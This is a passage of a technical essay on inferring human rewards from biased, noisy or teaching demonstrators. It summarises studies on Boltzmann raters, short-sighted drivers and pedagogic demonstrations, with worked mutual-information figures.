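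Asking raters whether they accept a correction is a safeguard, but their answers may change. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people what was rational in Allais's bets and then argued for one of the answers, and some participants changed their minds. Developers who want approval for a correction should also present the case against it and ask again later, because approval that follows a one-sided argument would be a weak reason to overrule someone's original choice.

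## Why some biased choices reveal more than rational ones

Biases can also help a learner. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan argue that a learner with the right rater model can sometimes infer more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one. They rely on three premises:

1. A choice tells the learner something about the reward only if the person would have chosen differently under some other plausible reward.
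2. A rational person often does the same thing under many different rewards.
3. Some biases make a person's behaviour vary more with the reward.

The paper's main example is a driver who wants to merge between two slower cars. A driver who plans far enough ahead merges the same way whether or not they care much about speed. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed swings out to overtake, which reveals the preference.

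### Measuring the information in a choice

Mutual information measures how much seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, on average. Uncertainty is usually measured by entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. Two equally likely rewards have an entropy of 1 bit, and 64 have 6 bits. The mutual information between a person's reward and their behaviour is the entropy of the reward before the learner sees the behaviour minus the average entropy afterwards. No inference method can reduce average log loss, relative to the prior, by more than this amount.

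In the earlier example, A is better than B, and the learner assigns equal probability to a reward gap of 1 and a gap of 3. A rational rater always picks A, so the learner stays at 50–50. A rater with β = 1 picks A 73% of the time if the gap is 1 and 95% of the time if it is 3.

1. Averaged over the two gaps, the rater picks A 84% of the time. The entropy of the choice is 0.630 bits.
2. For someone who already knew the gap, the entropy of the choice would be 0.840 bits at a gap of 1 and 0.275 bits at a gap of 3, or 0.558 on average.
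3. Knowing the gap therefore reduces uncertainty about the choice by 0.07 bits. Mutual information is symmetric, so seeing the choice also reduces uncertainty about the gap by 0.07 bits.

| β | Picks A if the gap is 1 | Picks A if the gap is 3 | Information per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 82% | 0.035 bits |
| 1 | 73% | 95% | 0.072 bits |
| 2 | 88% | 99.8% | 0.055 bits |
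| 5 | 99.3% | over 99.9% | 0.003 bits |
| infinite | 100% | 100% | 0 |

At β = 0, the rater is equally likely to choose either option whatever the gap is, so the learner can't tell whether the gap is 1 or 3. At high values of β, almost all the information comes from mistakes, which suggest that the gap is 1, but the rater rarely makes them. The information per choice peaks at about 0.076 bits, near β = 1.25. Even at β = 1, the learner needs roughly 11 choices to become 95% sure if the gap is 1, or 17 if it is 3.

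The more consistent rater is still more useful when the learner doesn't know which option is better. If the learner knows only that the options' rewards differ by 1, a rational rater's choice would provide one full bit, while a choice at β = 1 would provide 0.16 bits.

### Two propositions

Chan, Critch and Dragan prove that in some environments, rational behaviour carries no information about the reward, while some irrational behaviour identifies it completely.

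In a small case of their construction, there are three states, two actions and eight possible rewards, numbered 1 to 8. One action always earns the reward's number, and the other earns nothing. A rational person takes the first action in every state, whatever the number is. There are also eight ways to assign an action to each of the three states, so a person could number these policies and follow policy 5 when the reward is 5. An observer who knew the numbering could then identify the reward exactly, learning all 3 bits of information about it. Chan, Critch and Dragan admit that this kind of irrationality is contrived, and it is closer to a secret code than to any bias that people have.

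Their other proposition is about Boltzmann-rational people. Suppose one option is worth θ, which could be any whole number from 1 up to some limit, and the other is worth 0. A rational person always takes the first option. A Boltzmann-rational person takes it with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βθ)), which differs for every θ, so their policy identifies θ exactly, however many values are possible.

The proof assumes that the learner sees the whole policy, meaning the exact probabilities. A learner that sees only choices has much less information. At β = 1, the person makes a mistake about once in 22,000 choices if θ is 10 and once in 60,000 if θ is 11, so the learner would need roughly 200,000 choices to be 95% sure which value is correct. In the two-gap example, a single choice provides 0.07 bits of information, compared with 1 bit from the exact policy.

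Both propositions are existence claims and leave open how common such environments are. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, found that optimal behaviour can be very informative about where actions lead, which is a different question from what the agent is maximising. They consider an observer who knows what the agent is maximising but starts with a uniform prior over all possible environments with n states and m actions. Learning the optimal policy gives this observer exactly n log₂ m bits about the environment, or 10 bits with ten states and two actions. No policy that always takes the same action in a given state could provide more.

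The reason is that swapping the effects of two actions turns an environment where one policy is best into an equally likely one where another is best, so by symmetry every policy is equally likely to be optimal. In Chan, Critch and Dragan's constructions, however, the same policy is optimal under every possible reward, so observing it reveals nothing about the reward. Whether rational behaviour is informative therefore depends on what the observer is unsure about.

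### What the simulations found

The main simulations in *Human irrationality* used the same 20 random worlds and 64 candidate rewards as the earlier comparison of right and wrong rater models. This time, the learner always had the correct model of the simulated person's bias, including its exact strength, and inferred the reward from 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour.

With enough data, every type of irrationality except loss aversion had at least one setting that allowed better inference than perfect rationality, and the advantage grew with more data. Many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference worse, so the result doesn't show that people's actual biases are at strengths that improve inference.

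The loss-averse model may have failed because it also takes the logarithm of each reward's size, which compresses differences. Rewards of 3 and 4, for example, become 1.39 and 1.61.

With 30 steps, simulated optimists were the most informative, followed by people with an "illusion of control". The simulation models this second bias by raising each outcome's probability to a power n and rescaling. The most informative setting was n = 0.1, which makes an 80–20 chance look like 53–47. A person with this bias underestimates their control over events, so the label is misleading for this result.

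A small gridworld shows how a bias can help reward inference. A person walks on slippery ice towards one of two rewards and has to avoid holes.

- **Short-sightedness.** One reward is worth 4, and a nearer one is worth either 1 or 0. A rational person makes a detour around a hole to reach the larger reward in both cases. Someone who plans only five steps ahead heads for the nearer one if it is worth anything.
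- **Optimism.** On some squares next to a hole, a rational person steps away from the hole whichever reward is larger. An optimist ignores the danger and heads for the larger reward.

The driving task tested short-sightedness in a more realistic setting. Simulated drivers planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead. The Bayesian learner had to work out which of four weights the driver placed on speed, so it could gain at most log 4, or 1.39 nats, of information (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Another method searched over all possible weights.

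| Planning horizon | Information gained by the Bayesian learner | Similarity of learned and true weights | Score when driving by the learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.696 nats | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 steps | 0.562 nats | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 steps | 0.004 nats | 0.350 | 0.856 |

A similarity of 1 means that the weights have the right proportions, and a score of 1 is the best possible.

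The information gains depend on how the four weights divided between overtaking and merging. Drivers who planned 3 or 5 steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged. Seeing which manoeuvre the driver chose would provide log 2, or 0.693 nats, if two of the four weights led to overtaking, and 0.562 nats if only one did. These values match the results for 3 and 5 steps almost exactly. At 7 steps, all four kinds of driver merged in much the same way, so the learner gained almost no information.

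The evidence in the last two columns is weaker because it comes from a single true reward, and because the search avoided getting stuck by starting from the true weights, which wouldn't be known for a real driver. Higher similarity also didn't always mean a higher score. Learning from the 5-step driver gave less accurate weights than learning from the 3-step driver, but led to better driving.

### A weak comparison

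Real raters make mistakes, so a Boltzmann rater seems a fairer standard of comparison than a perfectly rational one. In the random worlds with 30 steps of data, Boltzmann noise with β = 10 ranked third, behind optimism and the misnamed illusion of control. It ranked above the best settings of the other systematic biases, including all three forms of short-sightedness. Random mistakes alone therefore seem to provide much of the advantage over rationality.

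In the two-gap example, the rational rater's choice between A and B is uninformative partly because the question is badly chosen. Suppose the learner knows that a third option, C, is better than B by 2. Asked to choose between A and C, the rational rater picks A if A's lead over B is 3 and C if it is 1. That answer provides the whole bit, about 14 times as much information as a choice between A and B at β = 1. A rater with β = 1 choosing between A and C would provide only 0.16 bits.

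Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, study decisions where this happens without a specially chosen option. Their running example is a doctor who has to decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Treating someone unnecessarily has a cost of c, and failing to treat a heart attack has a cost of 1 − c. If the probability of a heart attack is q, then

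- treating has an expected cost of c(1 − q), and
- not treating has an expected cost of (1 − c)q.

The doctor should treat whenever q is at least c. If the doctor starts treating patients at a probability of 10%, then c is 0.1, and the doctor considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. If every diagnosis were certain, any error-free doctor would make the same decisions whatever the value of c, so c would remain unknown.

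Laidlaw and Russell prove that the number of decisions needed to estimate c is inversely proportional to the acceptable error, provided that enough cases fall near the threshold. Halving the error therefore takes twice as many decisions, whereas halving it when estimating a gap from how often a noisy rater makes mistakes takes four times as many. They also show that a learner can sometimes recover c from the decisions of a doctor who ignores part of the evidence, especially if the learner knows which part.

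Their learner needs to know the probabilities the doctor faces, which is a strong assumption. But the result undermines the idea that error-free choices are uninformative in general. A learner that can choose its questions may learn more by asking about difficult trade-offs than by relying on the rater to have a useful bias.

### What if the rater model is wrong?

The extra information in the two-gap example comes entirely from the rater's error rate, so using it requires knowing what causes the errors. If the gap is 1 but the rater's β is 3, a learner that assumes β = 1 will estimate the gap as 3.

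Carelessness can have the same effect. An otherwise perfect rater who answered at random 10% of the time would pick A 95% of the time whatever the size of the gap, so the mistakes would contain no information about it. A learner that assumed β = 1 would again infer a gap of about 3.

Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated people because experimenters can't assign a bias to a volunteer or check what the volunteer really wants. In their simulations, approximate models of a bias often beat the Boltzmann rule, but that is a lower standard than beating inference from a rational rater's choices. They acknowledge that benefiting from irrationality still requires a precise model. They close by suggesting that it is probably easier to model people's irrationality than to make people rational, which may be right, but an imprecise model could lose the advantage.

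### When the extra information matters

In the original two-gap problem, a planner choosing between A and B doesn't need to know the gap, because A is better either way. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* turns this into a general test, in which ambiguity about the reward is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use.

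The driving task partly illustrates this. With a long enough planning horizon, all four weights on speed lead to much the same merge, so an assistant that will only face that merge gains little from knowing the exact weight.

A new situation can change this, as Chan, Critch and Dragan show with another proposition. In a version of their construction, a reward is worth either 1 or 3, and the person could previously get it for certain. Now the planner must choose between nothing and a gamble with a 40% chance of the reward and a 60% chance of losing 1. The gamble is worth −0.2 if the reward is worth 1 and 0.6 if it is worth 3, so the planner needs to know the reward's value. A rational person would have behaved the same way earlier in both cases, but a Boltzmann-rational person's policy would have revealed the value.

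The rational person's choice in the new gamble would reveal it too. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* cites earlier work that reduced ambiguity by combining behaviour from several tasks.

Short-sighted behaviour can also fail to reveal the comparisons a patient planner needs to decide where to go. Someone who considers only the next reward might choose between coffee and tea in a café, and between a novel and a magazine in a bookshop. Their mistakes can show how much they prefer one drink to the other, or one item to the other, but not whether they would rather be in the café or the bookshop.

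Skalse and Abate's theorems about which rewards a hyperbolic rater's choices fail to rule out also apply to short planning horizons. The theorems are compatible with the simulations because the simulations restricted the learner to a small set of candidate rewards. In the random worlds, for example, the learner knew that seven of the ten states had no reward, which rules out most of the alternatives that Skalse and Abate consider.

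### People who try to be informative

A rater who knows a machine is learning from them might deliberately behave less efficiently. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) models a teacher who chooses demonstrations according to how likely an observer is to infer the right reward from them.

Suppose white tiles are always safe, orange tiles are equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and a white route and an orange route are equally long. Someone who is only trying to complete the task avoids orange if it is dangerous and picks a route at random if it is safe. Their choice provides an average of 0.31 bits of information about whether orange is safe. A teacher who always takes the orange route when it is safe, and the white route otherwise, provides the full 1 bit without taking a longer or more dangerous route.

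In one experiment, Ho and colleagues told 59 people which of three squares held a reward. Some only had to reach it, while others had to show a partner where it was. For two of the squares, one of two routes made the destination clearer. People showing a partner took the clearer route in an average of 1.82 out of three rounds, compared with 1.05 for people who only had to reach the reward.

Another experiment, with 58 people, used tiles of three colours, and each colour was either safe or dangerous. People who were showing which colours were safe walked over more of the safe colours than people who were simply doing the task, and sometimes went in loops. They revisited squares 1.38 times on average, against 0.10 for the others, but won about as many points. A standard algorithm inferred the rewards more accurately from their behaviour, even though it assumed that everyone was simply doing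 the task.

This is better evidence than the simulated biases provide, because the behaviour came from real people and the benefit didn't depend on an accurate model of it. However, the rewards were assigned and the worlds were tiny.

Should the learner also assume that people are teaching? Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compare a literal learner, which assumes that people are simply doing the task, with a pedagogic learner, which assumes that they are teaching. They prove that wrongly assuming teaching is never better than wrongly assuming its absence:

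1. A literal learner does at least as well with a teacher as with someone simply doing the task, because the teacher adapts to that learner.
2. With someone simply doing the task, a literal learner does at least as well as a pedagogic one, because its rater model is correct.
3. A literal learner with a teacher therefore does at least as well as a pedagogic learner with someone simply doing the task.

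In the tile example, if someone simply doing the task takes the white route, there is a two-thirds probability that the orange tiles are dangerous. A pedagogic learner would be certain that they are, which the evidence doesn't justify.

Milli and Dragan then tested both learners on the demonstrations from the coloured-tile experiment. The literal learner inferred the reward slightly more accurately even from people who were trying to teach, though the difference wasn't significant. In simulations where people followed the teaching model exactly, the pedagogic learner had done better.

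Part of the reason may be that only 70% of the people trying to teach fitted the teaching model better than the literal one. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the pedagogic learner's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed. But the pedagogic learner was still more accurate, so real people must have differed from the model in other ways too. Giving the learner a mixed model, which predicted people's actions far better, didn't improve its inferences.

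Milli and Dragan point out that a rater model can predict behaviour better and still lead to worse inferences about the reward. They give an example with two possible rewards and nine observations. The model that predicts the behaviour better gives the nine true rewards a combined probability of 0.125, while the worse one gives them 0.148. (The paper prints 0.099 for the worse model, an arithmetic slip that would reverse the conclusion.)

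The worse model recovers the rewards better because two errors cancel out. The learner initially treats the rewards as equally likely, but one of them produced six of the nine observations, and the worse model happens to favour it. No learner could do better on average than one with the correct prior and an exactly correct rater model. But when models are imperfect, developers should test how well a learner recovers known rewards as well as how well it predicts behaviour.

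People can also be informative without trying to be. *Accounting For Human Learning When Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) found small examples in which a machine could infer more from someone still learning than from someone noisily rational. As with the simulated biases, a wrong model of the person could lead to poor inferences.

### Training people to be short-sighted

Chan, Critch and Dragan suggest that people could learn to act irrationally, for example short-sightedly, when demonstrating a task to a robot. They call for user studies, but no published experiment appears to have tested the idea.

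The closest test comes from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, who trained people to judge clips by partial return, a short-sighted measure. In a new game, the trained people chose the clip with the higher partial return 86% of the time, compared with 60% for untrained people.

In that game, the rewards learned from trained people also led to good behaviour more often than those learned from untrained people. The worse result in the original game came at least partly from the choice of clips. Almost all the comparisons were between clips of equal length, and adding the same amount to the reward for every move does not affect such a comparison. A learner could therefore infer a reward of +1 per move instead of −1, and a vehicle following this reward might drive around forever instead of finishing.

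Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added 50 artificial comparisons in which one clip reached the goal early and the other kept going. Learning from partial return then improved for every group. So short-sighted judgments can be useful if the comparisons are chosen to supply the information those judgments leave out.

Another proposal is to collect different kinds of judgment from people. Judgments of outcomes show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while judgments of decisions show that buying a ticket is a mistake. Collecting both seems more promising than replacing people's normal judgments with short-sighted ones.

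Asking people to show what matters in their demonstrations looks like a better first step than training them in a bias. Ho and colleagues' participants did this with brief instructions, which helped a standard algorithm. Short-sighted demonstrations could also be dangerous outside a simulator, since the informative drivers in the merging task were the ones who left the road.

A direct comparison would be fairly easy to run. Experimenters could assign people rewards in a driving simulator and ask them to drive normally, to plan only a moment ahead, or to show an observer their assigned reward. The learner would then infer each reward and use it to drive on a different road.
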